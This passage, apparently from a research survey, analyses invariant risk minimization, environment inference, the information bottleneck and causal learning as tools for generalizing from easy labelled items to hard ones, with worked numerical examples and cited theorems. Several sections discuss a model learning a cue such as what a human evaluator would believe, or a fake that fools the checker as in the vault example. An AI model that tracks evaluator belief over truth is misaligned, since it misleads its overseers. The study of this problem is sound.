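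IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) be the model's average error (or other loss) in environment e. The objective has two levels:

The objective is to minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e.

The sum is ordinary training error. The constraint means that keeping Φ and retraining the classifier on any one environment alone could not improve the model. If Φ outputs the cue, the constraint fails, because the best classifier is 95% confident in Band 1 and 85% in Band 2. If Φ outputs the rule feature, the best classifier is 80% confident in both. A Φ that outputs a constant also satisfies the constraint, but its error is higher, so minimizing the sum rules it out.

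This objective is hard to optimize, since checking the constraint means solving another training problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead, in a version called IRMv1:

Minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number fixed at 1. The derivative measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in environment e. If it is zero in every environment, the current scale is the best one for all of them. The weight λ sets how much the derivative penalty matters relative to accuracy, and λ = 0 reduces the objective to ERM.

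In the two-band example, labels and features are coded as ±1, and the error is half the squared difference between prediction and label. A model that predicts 0.8 times the cue has errors of 0.10 in Band 1 and 0.26 in Band 2, for a total of 0.36. Its derivatives are −0.08 and +0.08, because its predictions are too small in magnitude in Band 1 and too large in Band 2, so the penalty is 0.0128λ. A model that predicts 0.6 times the rule feature has an error of 0.32 in each band, for a total of 0.64, and no penalty. The second model has the lower IRMv1 objective once λ exceeds about 22.

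Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on colored images of handwritten digits. They labeled each image by whether its digit was below 5, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. Color matched the label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 75% maximum for a model that ignores color.

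Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRM's settings in this comparison were chosen using performance on the test environment. That is impossible without labels for hard items. They reran the experiment with a squared-error loss and random settings, and IRMv1 still generally beat ERM. But the IRMv1 model that did best on the training objective was notably worse on the test environment than a model that always outputs zero.

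### When the rule feature also gets less reliable

The two-band example assumes that the rule feature is equally reliable in both bands. Suppose it matches 90% of the labels in Band 1 but 80% in Band 2, because the model makes more arithmetic errors on longer sums. The rule of addition is the same in both bands, but the feature that the model extracts relates to the label differently in each, so a strict invariance test rejects that feature along with the cue.

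Arjovsky and colleagues' definition allows for some extra noise by letting the variance of the label, given its causes, differ between environments as long as its average stays the same. This works for numerical labels, since a noisier measurement can have the same average as a precise one. But with labels of ±1, extra errors pull the average toward zero. When the rule feature is +1, the average label is 0.8 in Band 1 and 0.6 in Band 2, which suggests that the allowance doesn't cover this case. Kamath and colleagues make a related point about the colored digits, where flipping a label isn't the same as adding independent noise.

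Replacing the strict test with a penalty is more promising. Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to return an approximately invariant solution when the data are approximately invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three environments, where the rule feature matches between 74.5% and 75.5% of the labels. Only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the exact constraint in the linear form on which IRMv1 is based. However, they note that IRMv1 with a fixed λ could tolerate such small differences.

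A drop of ten points is another matter. Compare three models on the modified bands:

| Model | Total error plus penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.8 × cue | 0.36 + 0.0128λ |
| 0.7 × rule feature | 0.51 + 0.0098λ |
| Always zero | 1 |

The cue model has the lowest total when λ is below 50, and the zero model has the lowest when λ is above 50. The rule model never has the lowest total. Both features lose ten points between the bands, so the penalty does not favor either one, and the cue is more accurate. A penalty can give the rule model the lowest total only if the rule feature's reliability varies less than the cue's. This is a serious limitation for easy-to-hard generalization, because a model presumably gets worse at applying a rule as problems get harder.

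### How many environments it takes

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear regression in which the label is Y = γ · Z₁ + ε. Z₁ contains the rule features, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. The cues Z₂ may be correlated with Z₁ and ε in any way. The model receives only a d-dimensional linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂, from which a linear map can recover Z₁.

Suppose Φ has rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions of the input. If there are more than d − r + d/r training environments and they are diverse enough, a predictor that satisfies the invariance condition in all of them satisfies it in every possible environment. For d = 20, that requires more than 19 environments when r = 5 and more than 12 when r = 10.

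The diversity condition, called linear general position, requires that for every nonzero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one per environment, span more than d − r dimensions. Roughly, each environment must rule out a possibility that the others leave open. Two random halves of the same dataset don't qualify, because they have the same distribution.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that this theorem doesn't connect the rank of Φ to the objective, so it doesn't guarantee that solving the objective gives a good predictor. They analyze classification with unlimited data from each environment. The label determines the averages of the rule features and the cues, and both have Gaussian noise. Only the cues' averages and variances differ between environments. They find that for linear models, outside degenerate cases, IRM's best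 solution is the ideal invariant predictor if there are more environments than cue dimensions, and otherwise it uses the cues.

For example, suppose two cues, length and formatting, are each measured by a score with a variance of 1. In Band 1, right answers average +3 on length and +1 on formatting, and wrong answers average −3 and −1. In Band 2, the averages for the two cues are swapped. Each cue's relation to the label changes between bands, but the sum of the scores averages +4 for right answers and −4 for wrong ones in both, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. Adding the sum to the rule features lowers the training error, so IRM selects the model that includes it, even if neither score is informative on hard items. If there were a third band in which right answers averaged +3 on both scores, the sum would violate the constraint.

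In general, with k cue dimensions and at most k environments, such a combination exists if the cues' averages are linearly independent across environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using only the cues can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the ideal invariant predictor in every environment where the combined cue is strong enough.

The SNLI classifier of Gururangan and colleagues relied on many small patterns in wording. If each of those counts as a separate dimension, three or four difficulty bands are nowhere near enough. (This is an extrapolation, since word patterns are not Gaussian and language models are not linear.)

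For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant but isn't:

1. They draw a ball around the typical cue values of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its data.
2. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the rule features. Outside them, it uses the cues as well, just as ERM would.
3. IRM's penalty on this predictor is exponentially small in the number of cue dimensions, because so few training items fall outside the balls.
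4. In a new environment whose cue values are far from all the balls, the predictor behaves like ERM on almost every item. If the cues also reverse strongly enough there, it gets nearly everything wrong.

Telling this predictor apart from the ideal one would take exponentially many samples. The construction proves that such a predictor exists and incurs only a small penalty, but it doesn't prove that training would find it. Still, a small penalty on easy items doesn't guarantee that a predictor will work on hard items with very different cue values.

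Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove without assuming linearity that, under several conditions, an exact solution to a version of the two-level objective minimizes the worst error over all environments. One condition is that every feature invariant in training is invariant everywhere, and they leave open when this holds in their general setting. Another is that the training data cover the whole range of the rule feature, a condition that fails when hard items lie outside the range of easy ones. For classification, they also require that the rule feature never fully determine the label. By inference, their theorem doesn't cover a model that checks sums perfectly, though this doesn't mean that IRM would fail there.

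### Predictors that pass the penalty without being invariant

Kamath and colleagues found a problem with the penalty that adding environments doesn't solve. Their setup is the same as the two bands, with one rule feature, one cue and unlimited data. In their example, the rule feature matches 90% of the labels, and the cue matches 80% in one training environment and 75% in the other. The full IRM objective gives a predictor that uses only the rule feature. The linear version, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows, gives one that depends on the cue even more than ERM's predictor does.

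This happens because the penalty checks only whether rescaling all the predictions together would help. True invariance requires the average label for each output value to be the same in every environment. The predictor that Kamath and colleagues found outputs about 0.96 when both features indicate +1, and about 0.29 when the rule feature indicates +1 and the cue indicates −1. In both training environments, the first value is too high and the second is too low. The two errors cancel, so rescaling doesn't help and the penalty is zero.

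In a test environment where the cue matches only 10% of the labels, half the average squared error is 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the linear version. Adding more training environments in which the cue matches over 72% of the labels doesn't change which predictor is chosen. In training runs on colored digits, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally badly, so the harm in practice was smaller than the theory predicts for perfect optimization.

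When several predictors are invariant, even the full objective can select a poor one. It selects the one with the lowest training error, and Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which another invariant predictor has a lower worst-case error over all environments.

### Whether IRM needs fewer samples

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare how much data the two methods need and find that the result depends on where the cue comes from.

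In the first case, called covariate shift, the label's relation to the full input is the same in every environment, and only the mix of inputs changes. IRM and ERM then converge to the same predictor. To get within ν of the lowest possible error with probability 1 − δ, ERM needs about (8L²/ν²) · log(2H/δ) samples, where L bounds the loss and H is the number of candidate models. For large H, the formula for IRM has 4H in place of 2H, so IRM needs slightly more samples than ERM.

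In the second case, the label produces the cue, or a common cause produces both. ERM then keeps using the cue no matter how much data it is trained on. IRM gets within about √ε of the right predictor using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed violation of the constraint. The proof covers linear and polynomial models, and for polynomials of degree p in n input dimensions, the number of environments must grow as nᵖ. IRM's benefit is that it converges to a better predictor, which comparing sample sizes alone would not show.

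Ahuja and colleagues tested this on a version of the colored digits for each of the three causal routes. IRM did much better than ERM when the label produced the color. When a common cause linked the two, IRM's error was 45% and ERM's was 70%, so IRM was barely better than guessing. When selection created the link, neither method had a clear advantage. In that version the digit fully determines the label, just as the content of a sum determines whether it is correct. IRM may therefore help little with a cue created by difficulty ratings, at least if the rule is exact and the model can extract it.

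### What could serve as environments

Every version of the invariance test uses labels, which the hard items lack, so the training environments must come from the easy items. A useful split changes how reliable the cue is but keeps the rule feature's relation to the label the same. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that the method needs. The following assessment of four ways to split easy items is an inference from these requirements.

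Difficulty bands are the obvious choice, because a cue that fails on hard items may already be weaker in the harder of the easy bands. But the rule feature may weaken too. This is guaranteed, for example, if difficulty is the share of people who answer wrongly and the model extracts the rule about as people do, because the rule feature then matches fewer labels in the harder band. The number of digits in a sum is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's answers, although longer sums still cause more slips.

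Using difficulty bands also requires an assumption about what happens beyond the last band. Suppose the distribution of the data changes continuously with difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and labeled data is available at every level up to 0.25. Kamath and colleagues prove that this may not be enough to identify the features that are invariant over the whole scale, because the relation between a feature and the label can change direction at higher levels. Two difficulty levels almost always suffice for the full IRM objective if the change is analytic and there are finitely many possible inputs. Analytic change is much smoother than continuous change, and its behavior on any short stretch determines its behavior everywhere. Easy data cannot show whether the change is analytic or only continuous.

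Sources may make better environments than difficulty bands, because writers differ in their habits even when the problems are equally difficult. The hypothesis-only classifiers of Gururangan and colleagues did better on SNLI than on MultiNLI, so treating the two datasets as environments might expose cues in the wording. A habit that both groups of crowd workers share to the same degree would still go unnoticed. Using topics as environments has similar strengths and weaknesses. Answer style may predict correctness well in one subject and poorly in another, but the model may also apply the rule better in one subject than in the other.

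Splitting the data by annotator is the least promising option. Peters and colleagues exclude differences between environments that act on the label itself, and changing who supplies the labels can be such a difference. If all the annotators are right on easy items, the labels stay the same, but the annotators' beliefs then match the truth in every environment, so the split provides no information about that cue.

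### Inferring the environments

When a dataset has no natural environments, an algorithm can try to construct them. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces a method for this called EIIL. It first trains a reference model, usually with ERM, and freezes it. It then searches for the split of the training data on which the reference model most violates invariance, and trains a new model on the two parts with IRM or another method that uses environments.

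If the reference model relies only on the cue, the split that violates invariance most puts the items where cue and label agree in one group and the rest in the other. In the first two-band example, these groups contain 1,800 and 200 items. The cue matches every label in the first group and none in the second, compared with 95% and 85% in the original bands. The rule feature matches 80% in both groups. On the colored digits, EIIL beat IRM trained with the environments that the dataset's designers had supplied. On photos of water birds and land birds, where the background was the cue, EIIL raised accuracy on the worst-off group by 18% relative to ordinary training.

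EIIL works best when the reference model relies on the cue. If the reference model relied on the rule feature instead, the method would separate the 1,600 items whose labels match the rule feature from the 400 whose labels don't. The cue matches 90% of the labels in both groups, so the second model would keep the cue and discard the rule feature. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference model uses a mixture of the two, the inferred split may still help but might not be the most informative one.

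No method can avoid this problem using the pooled data alone. Suppose feature A matches 80% of the labels and feature B matches 90%. A could be the rule feature and B the cue, or the reverse. The pooled data is the same in both cases, so any given method infers the same environments and learns the same predictor. If it keeps the rule feature in one case, it keeps the cue in the other. To do better, it needs an assumption (such as EIIL's, that ERM relies on the cue) or additional information.

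*ZIN* (2022) takes the second approach. Each item comes with auxiliary information, which for an easy item might be its source or the date it was written. The method learns a function that assigns items to environments from this information. It fits a separate classifier in each environment and looks for the assignment that gives these classifiers the greatest advantage over a single shared one. It then trains the representation to make that advantage small. The paper derives conditions that are necessary and sufficient, in a fairly general setting, for this to identify the invariant features. It also criticizes an earlier two-stage method because its split depends on the initial model and comes with no guarantee. Both criticisms apply to EIIL.

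### A cue that is perfect on every easy item

All of these methods need the cue's reliability to vary somewhere in the easy data. If the cue matches every label in both bands, its relation to the label is the same in each, so it passes the invariance test. It would also pass under any other split of the same items. EIIL can't help, because there are no items on which the cue and the label disagree. IRM's objective favors neither feature if the rule feature is also perfect, and favors the cue if the rule feature is only 80% accurate.

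A nearly perfect cue is almost as hard to detect. If it matches 99.9% of the labels in Band 1 and 99.8% in Band 2, we should expect one mismatch per thousand items in Band 1 and two per thousand in Band 2. We would need about 12,000 items per band for this difference to reach two standard errors.

Kamath and colleagues' positive result for analytic families doesn't help either, because its assumption excludes this case. If the cue's match rate were an analytic function of difficulty and equaled 100% over the whole easy range, it would also equal 100% on hard items. The match rate of a cue that is perfect on easy items and then fails therefore can't be an analytic function of difficulty.

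One cue of this kind is what a human evaluator would believe. Splitting the easy items by topic, source or difficulty doesn't expose it. Exposing it requires labeled items that evaluators get wrong, so the correct labels have to come from something other than the evaluators' judgment.

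## When hard items lie outside the range of easy ones

A model that has rejected every cue can still fail on hard items. Even if its answers depend only on rule features, the easy labels may determine how those features combine into an answer only for the values that occur on easy items. A dataset's support is the range of values that occur in it with positive probability.

### A threshold that the easy labels leave open

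Suppose each item is a claim, and the rule feature is a score for how strongly the evidence favors it. The claim is true if the score is above 0. People can label a claim reliably only when the evidence is lopsided, so every easy item scores above 2 or below −2. (These numbers are all invented.) A model that puts the threshold at 0.8 gets every easy item right. If the hard items are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the model wrongly rejects those between 0 and 0.8, which are 40% of the hard items.

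Any threshold between −2 and 2 classifies every easy item correctly. A common choice is the midpoint between the lowest-scoring true item and the highest-scoring false one, which is 0 if the gap is symmetric around 0. But if people need more evidence to feel sure that a claim is true than to feel sure that it's false, the lowest-scoring easy true claim might be at 3.6 and the highest-scoring easy false one at −2, which would put the midpoint at 0.8.

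Labeling harder items narrows the gap. If people could label claims reliably down to scores of 0.5 and −0.5, any threshold that fits the labels would misclassify at most 25% of the hard items, down from a maximum of 50%.

Hard items can also lie outside the range of easy ones by combining familiar feature values in new ways. Suppose there are two considerations, a and b, and the correct answer is "true" when a + b is at least 0. On easy items, both are between 1 and 2 or both are between −2 and −1, which is part of what makes them easy. Using a + 2b instead of a + b would fit all the easy labels too. A hard item might have a = 1.5 and b = −1. The correct answer is "true", because a + b = 0.5, but a + 2b = −0.5, which gives "false". If the considerations always agree on easy items, the labels don't determine how to weigh them when they conflict.

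### The impossibility theorem

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no training method can guarantee success in this situation. As in Arjovsky and colleagues' regression model, Z₁ contains the rule features, Z₂ contains the cues, and the learner receives a linear mixture of the two. But the label is now a yes-or-no answer:

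Y = 1 if w · Z₁ ≥ 0, and Y = 0 otherwise, with each label then flipped with probability q.

The weights w and the flip probability q (below ½) are the same in every environment, and the flips are independent of both Z₁ and Z₂. No classifier can have an error below q. Because the distributions of Z₁ and Z₂ can change in any way across environments, only a classifier with the true boundary achieves q in all of them.

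The rule features have support overlap if every value they take in any environment also occurs in at least one training environment. The frequencies can differ, so a training set with 1% borderline items can overlap with a test set with 90% borderline items.

The theorem assumes that the rule features are bounded in training and that the true boundary has a gap on both sides. Under these conditions, every deterministic algorithm can return a classifier whose error exceeds q in some environment. The proof has four steps:

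1. Let c be the smallest distance from a training item to the true boundary, and M the largest length of a rule-feature vector in training. Changing the weights by at most c/(2M) moves each item's score by at most c/2, so no item changes sides.
2. Infinitely many boundaries therefore produce the same training labels.
3. The algorithm receives the same data whichever boundary is the true one, so it returns the same classifier, which can match only one of them.
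4. If another boundary is the true one, there is an input that the classifier gets wrong. In an environment that contains only this input, its error is 1 − q.

(The proof uses boundaries through the origin and at least two rule features. The evidence example fits if we add a second feature that always equals 1 and let its weight set the threshold.)

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a model can still succeed. A learner might put the threshold at 0 by luck or because of a good prior assumption, though the easy data couldn't confirm that choice. The last step also uses a worst-case environment, and ordinary hard items may cause less error. Collecting easy items from more sources doesn't help if they all leave the same gap. Removing the cues doesn't help either, because the argument concerns only the rule features.

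### Why numerical labels are different

IRM's guarantee for linear regression does not require support overlap between the training and test data. If the label is 3 at a score of 2 and 4.5 at a score of 3, and the relation is linear without noise, the slope must be 1.5 and the label at a score of 10 must be 15. Ahuja and colleagues show that training data from a bounded region can satisfy the guarantee's diversity condition, while the test data can lie anywhere. In classification, a yes-or-no label shows only which side of the boundary an item is on, so more than one boundary can fit the training data.

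This suggests that graded labels could help. If people reported how strongly the evidence favored each claim, and their reports matched the score, a line fitted to the easy items would cross zero at the correct threshold, 0. But people would have to judge the strength of the evidence reliably, not just its direction. The relation would also have to stay linear between −2 and 2, which we can't confirm from the easy items.

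### A cue that adds nothing can still do harm

Now suppose that the rule features of hard items stay within the easy range, but the cues don't. What IRM can do then depends on whether the rule features are fully informative, meaning that the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once they are known. In symbols, Y is independent of X given Φ*(X) in every environment, where X is the input, Y is the label, and Φ* extracts the rule features. If this fails in any environment, the features are partially informative. Random label errors don't make them partially informative, because the cue can't predict such errors.

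Ahuja and colleagues give an example with two features, based on one in Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. The rule feature is 0 or 1 and always equals the label. The cue is also 0 or 1 in training, and equals the rule feature with probability p, which is above ½ and varies by environment. We could think of the cue as the number of headings in an answer.

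Take a classifier with a rule weight of 1 and a cue weight of 0.6. It answers 1 if the weighted sum is at least 0.8, which is half the sum of the weights:

| Rule value | Cue value | Weighted sum | Answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows are the only combinations that can occur in training, so the classifier makes no training errors. The last row is a hard item with three headings, and the classifier gets it wrong.

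This classifier has zero training error, so ERM can return it. It also satisfies IRM's constraint when error is the share of wrong answers, since error can't be below zero in any environment. Both are true of every classifier whose rule weight is positive and larger in magnitude than its cue weight. Even infinitely many training environments of this kind wouldn't exclude these classifiers.

In the earlier two-band example, IRM could reject the cue because the rule feature was imperfect, so the best use of the cue differed between bands. Here the cue's match rate may also differ between bands, but the cue adds no information beyond the rule feature in either one, so the same classifier is optimal in both.

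Ahuja and colleagues generalize this to any number of features. They assume that the rule features and cues are bounded in training, that the training support of the rule features covers their test support, and that the rule features have a gap at the boundary. If every combination of rule and cue values in the test environments also occurs in training, both ERM and IRM succeed, even if they use the cue. If the cue can take arbitrary new values, both methods can return classifiers that use it, and every such classifier fails in some environment. This shows that both objectives permit such a classifier, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

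The condition on combinations also matters for a cue that matches every easy label. Even if the cue takes only familiar values on hard items, the combination of rule value 0 and cue value 1 never occurs in the easy data, so the guarantee for ERM and IRM doesn't apply.

Nagarajan and colleagues studied what training does when the rule features predict the label perfectly. They combined features of handwritten digits with a two-valued feature that imitated a background color, and trained a classifier that maximizes the gap between the two classes. As they raised the share of training images whose background matched the label from 50% to 100%, accuracy on images with the reversed background fell progressively. They attribute such failures to a geometric skew and a statistical skew that the correlation creates in the data. In the two-feature example, the widest-gap classifier ignores the cue.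 Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, eventually approaches that classifier, but very slowly.

### What reliable labels do to IRM

Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labeled by people have fully informative rule features, because people base their labels on the content. They give an exception in which an annotator can't make out the animal in a blurred photo and guesses from the background. The background then predicts the label better than the visible animal does alone.

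An easy item is like a sharp photo. Reliable labels contain few errors, and in particular few errors that follow a cue, so they tend to make the rule features fully informative. This is the case in which invariance alone adds least. (The step from informativeness to easy-to-hard generalization is an inference that neither paper draws.)

The conclusion depends on the model as well as the labels. If a model makes many arithmetic mistakes, the cue can still add information to the rule feature the model extracts, and IRM may be able to reject the cue. The problem should therefore be worse for more capable models. Labeling harder items could also help IRM if annotators fall back on a cue when they're unsure, and do so to different degrees in different environments, but the training set would then contain wrong labels.

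### How the information bottleneck chooses

Ahuja and colleagues propose a remedy based on the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what predicts the label and discard as much else as possible. They use the representation's entropy to measure how much it keeps. A feature with two equally likely values has 1 bit of entropy, and one with four equally likely values has 2 bits.

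In the two-feature example with p = 0.9, the rule feature alone has 1 bit of entropy and gives no errors. The cue alone also has 1 bit but gives a 10% error rate. Keeping both features gives no errors but has 1.47 bits. The method picks the lowest-entropy predictor that meets an error limit, so with a limit of zero it picks the rule feature alone.

Their general proof assumes that each cue in training is a linear function of the rule features plus some noise W, which is independent of them, bounded and averages zero. It runs as follows:

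1. Suppose a predictor achieves the lowest possible error and uses the cue. Its output is a part that depends on the rule features plus a multiple of W.
2. The predictor must be on the correct side of the boundary for every value of W, including values that push it toward the wrong side. Removing W therefore changes none of its answers in training.
3. Removing independent noise strictly lowers the entropy, so the predictor that uses the cue wasn't the one with the lowest entropy.

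The resulting predictor ignores the cue, so new cue values don't affect it. The rule features still need support overlap between easy and hard items, which the evidence example lacks. There, predictors with thresholds of 0 and 0.8 both use only the rule feature, so this argument gives no reason to prefer either.

The bottleneck can also select the wrong feature when the rule features are partially informative. Suppose the rule needs two binary features, which together take 2 bits, while a cue that follows the noisy label takes 1 bit and makes fewer errors. Minimizing entropy favors the cue, but IRM's constraint can reject it if the cue's reliability varies between environments. Ahuja and colleagues therefore choose the predictor with the lowest entropy among the accurate ones that satisfy IRM's constraint. In practice, they add a penalty on the variance of the model's outputs to IRMv1, because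 lowering the variance lowers an upper bound on the entropy.

They give the following guarantees for each method, where "overlap" means support overlap:

| Task | Rule features | Rule overlap | Cue overlap | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Full or partial | No | Yes or no | No | No | No | No |
| Classification | Full | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
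| Classification | Partial | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Classification | Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partial | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regression | Full | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Partial | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Each "yes" depends on further conditions. For example, the proof for the third row covers only binary features and requires the distributions of the rule features and the label noise to be the same in every environment. All the results concern linear models. If the input is a non-linear mixture of rule features and cues, someone must first undo the mixing, which is itself a difficult problem.

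### Would the bottleneck choose a perfect cue?

Ahuja and colleagues don't consider a cue that matches every training label, but their definitions let us work out what would happen. (The calculations in the next four paragraphs are inferences from their formulas.)

When p = 1 in the two-feature example, the rule feature alone, the cue alone and the two together all have 1 bit of entropy and give no errors, so the method ranks them equally. The proof fails at its last step because W is always zero, so removing it doesn't lower the entropy.

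The variance penalty leads to the same tie. Code the features and labels as ±1, and let u be the weight on the rule feature and v the weight on the cue. With the exponential loss that the paper uses for this example, the objective is

p · [e^−(u+v) + γ(u + v)²] + (1 − p) · [e^−(u−v) + γ(u − v)²],

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The first bracket comes from items on which the cue agrees with the label, and the second from items on which it disagrees. Both brackets contain the same function, so the best solution has u + v = u − v, which means v = 0. At γ = 0.58, a value used in the paper, the rule weight is then about 0.52. At p = 1 the second bracket disappears and only u + v matters. A cue weight of 0.52 and no rule weight would do just as well. Gradient descent starting from zero would give each feature a weight of 0.26, so the model would have no preference between the two answers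 when the features disagreed.

A nearly perfect cue causes a milder version of this problem. The pull toward u − v = 0.52 is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 100 times weaker at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.9, and removing the cue would take about 100 times as long.

The bottleneck can also favor one feature instead of producing a tie. Suppose the rule score is −3, −2, 2 or 3 with equal probability, while the cue is ±1 and always matches the label. The score has 2 bits of entropy and the cue has 1, so a linear model with the bottleneck would use the cue. If instead the rule feature had two values and the cue were a length with eight equally likely values, the model would use the rule feature. In both cases it would use the feature with less entropy on easy items, whether or not that feature works on hard ones. When the cue is what a human evaluator would believe, we should expect a tie, because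 belief and truth take the same values on every easy item.

### Results on images

Ahuja and colleagues tested the methods on four image datasets. Accuracy is in percent:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, color follows the digit | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Digits, color follows a noisy label | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Wild animals at a new camera location | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
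| Objects on colored backgrounds | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |

The paper classifies the rule features as partially informative only in the second dataset, where IRM helps most. On the other three, ERM with the bottleneck has or ties for the highest score. These results fit the theory, though the animal result is noisy, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points for ERM.

The bottleneck leaves much of the problem unsolved. On the first dataset, a model trained on digits whose colors were unrelated to the labels reached 99.0%, compared with 71.8% for the bottleneck. On the second, the researchers chose the settings using data from the test distribution, which isn't possible for hard items. When they used data from the training distribution instead, all four methods scored below 20%.

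Combining the two penalties can also do worse than using the bottleneck alone. In a linear test with fully informative features, ERM with the bottleneck had an error of 0% with three training environments and 2% with six, while IRM with the bottleneck had an error of 0% with three and 43% with six.

### Inferring causes from effects

The linear results don't show when a more complicated relation should hold beyond the training range. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that this depends on whether the model predicts effects from causes or infers causes from effects. They call the second task anti-causal. Recognizing a handwritten 7 is an example, because the writer's intention to write a 7 caused the marks on the page.

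They assume that the mechanism that turns causes into effects stays the same when the distribution of causes changes. They also suppose that such mechanisms are continuous, and that a model may learn the mechanism itself rather than just imitate it on the training data. If so, the model could plausibly predict the effects of causes outside the training range. They present this as an intuitive belief and don't prove it.

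The reverse relation, from effect to cause, gives less reason for optimism. In general, the probability of a cause given its effect depends on how common the possible causes are. The inverse of a simple function can also be complicated, sensitive to error, or hard to compute. The inverse of x + sin x can't be written with elementary functions, and the function is so flat near x = π that an error of 0.001 in its output can shift the inferred x by about 0.18. Multiplying two primes is easy, but no one knows an efficient way to recover them from a large product. With enough data, a model may still approximate a complicated inverse within the training range, but that gives little reason to trust it outside that range.

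Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that some inverses are simple, and that inferring a broad property of the cause can be much easier than inferring the whole cause. For example, a handwritten digit's label is far easier to recover than the writer's brain state. Their argument is therefore a reason for caution about anti-causal tasks in general, but doesn't show that any particular one will fail.

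The proposed remedy is to search for a cause and check it. Suppose we can query a deterministic causal model f and there are finitely many possible causes. For any effect y, we can try each cause x until f(x) = y or no causes are left, which either finds a valid cause or shows that none exists. For example, a model trained on products of one-digit primes may be unable to factor 8,633 directly, but trying the 24 primes up to 89 is enough to find that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

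A learned model can suggest which causes to try first. If it relies on a cue, its bad suggestions waste time, but the check rejects them before they can produce a wrong answer. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, works roughly like this. A neural network proposes moves, and a search tests them against the game's rules. Kilbertus and colleagues also cite an image model that repeatedly refines its guesses using a known model of how scenes produce images. It could identify more objects in a scene than it had seen together in training, which is a form of easy-to-hard generalization.

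The computation needed for search grows quickly. Finding which of 60 numbers add up to a target can mean checking 2⁶⁰ subsets, which would take about 36 years at a billion checks per second. Someone must also know the causal model over the whole range of possible causes, including those behind the hard items. A causal model learned from easy data may be wrong in the cases where the check matters. And, as with factoring, an item that people can check reliably and with reasonable effort counts as easy. This implies that searching and checking doesn't help with the items that remain hard.

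The check can also accept a wrong cause when two causes have the same effect. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that each effect has a unique cause when they claim that their procedure can't be fooled. In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, a real diamond and a good fake produce the same video. A search that stops at the first scene matching the video could return either one, even with a perfect model of the camera.

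## What causal representation learning can recover

The guarantees for the information bottleneck assume that the input is a linear mixture of rule features and cues, but text and images mix them in far more complicated ways. Causal representation learning tries to undo this mixing. It aims to recover the variables that generated the raw inputs, such as pixels or words, and the causal links among those variables.

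The input is X = f(V₁, …, Vₙ), where the variables V and the mixing function f are unknown. For easy-to-hard generalization, V would include the rule feature C and the cue S. A model that represented C and S as separate features could use C with no S mixed in. Most of the theory concerns identifiability, meaning that the data determine the variables up to stated ambiguities.

### Independent mechanisms

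Causal relations are worth looking for because they tend to hold when conditions change. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) bases this on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A variable's mechanism is its conditional distribution given its direct causes. According to the principle, no mechanism in a system influences another or gives information about it, so one can change while the others stay fixed.

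The paper's example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but the expected temperature at a given altitude is about the same in both, because the physics is the same. The reverse relation is less stable, because the probability that a station averaging 5 °C lies above 1,500 meters depends on how many high stations the country has.

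The related sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. When a moving finger makes a cube fall, many pixels change, but the only positions that change are those of the finger and the cube. A representation in which few things change is therefore a good candidate for the causal one.

This hypothesis is presumably less useful when the change is large, and the change from easy questions to hard ones may be large. Hard questions can differ from easy ones in length, vocabulary, topic and the rate of wrong answers all at once.

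### Why one dataset is not enough

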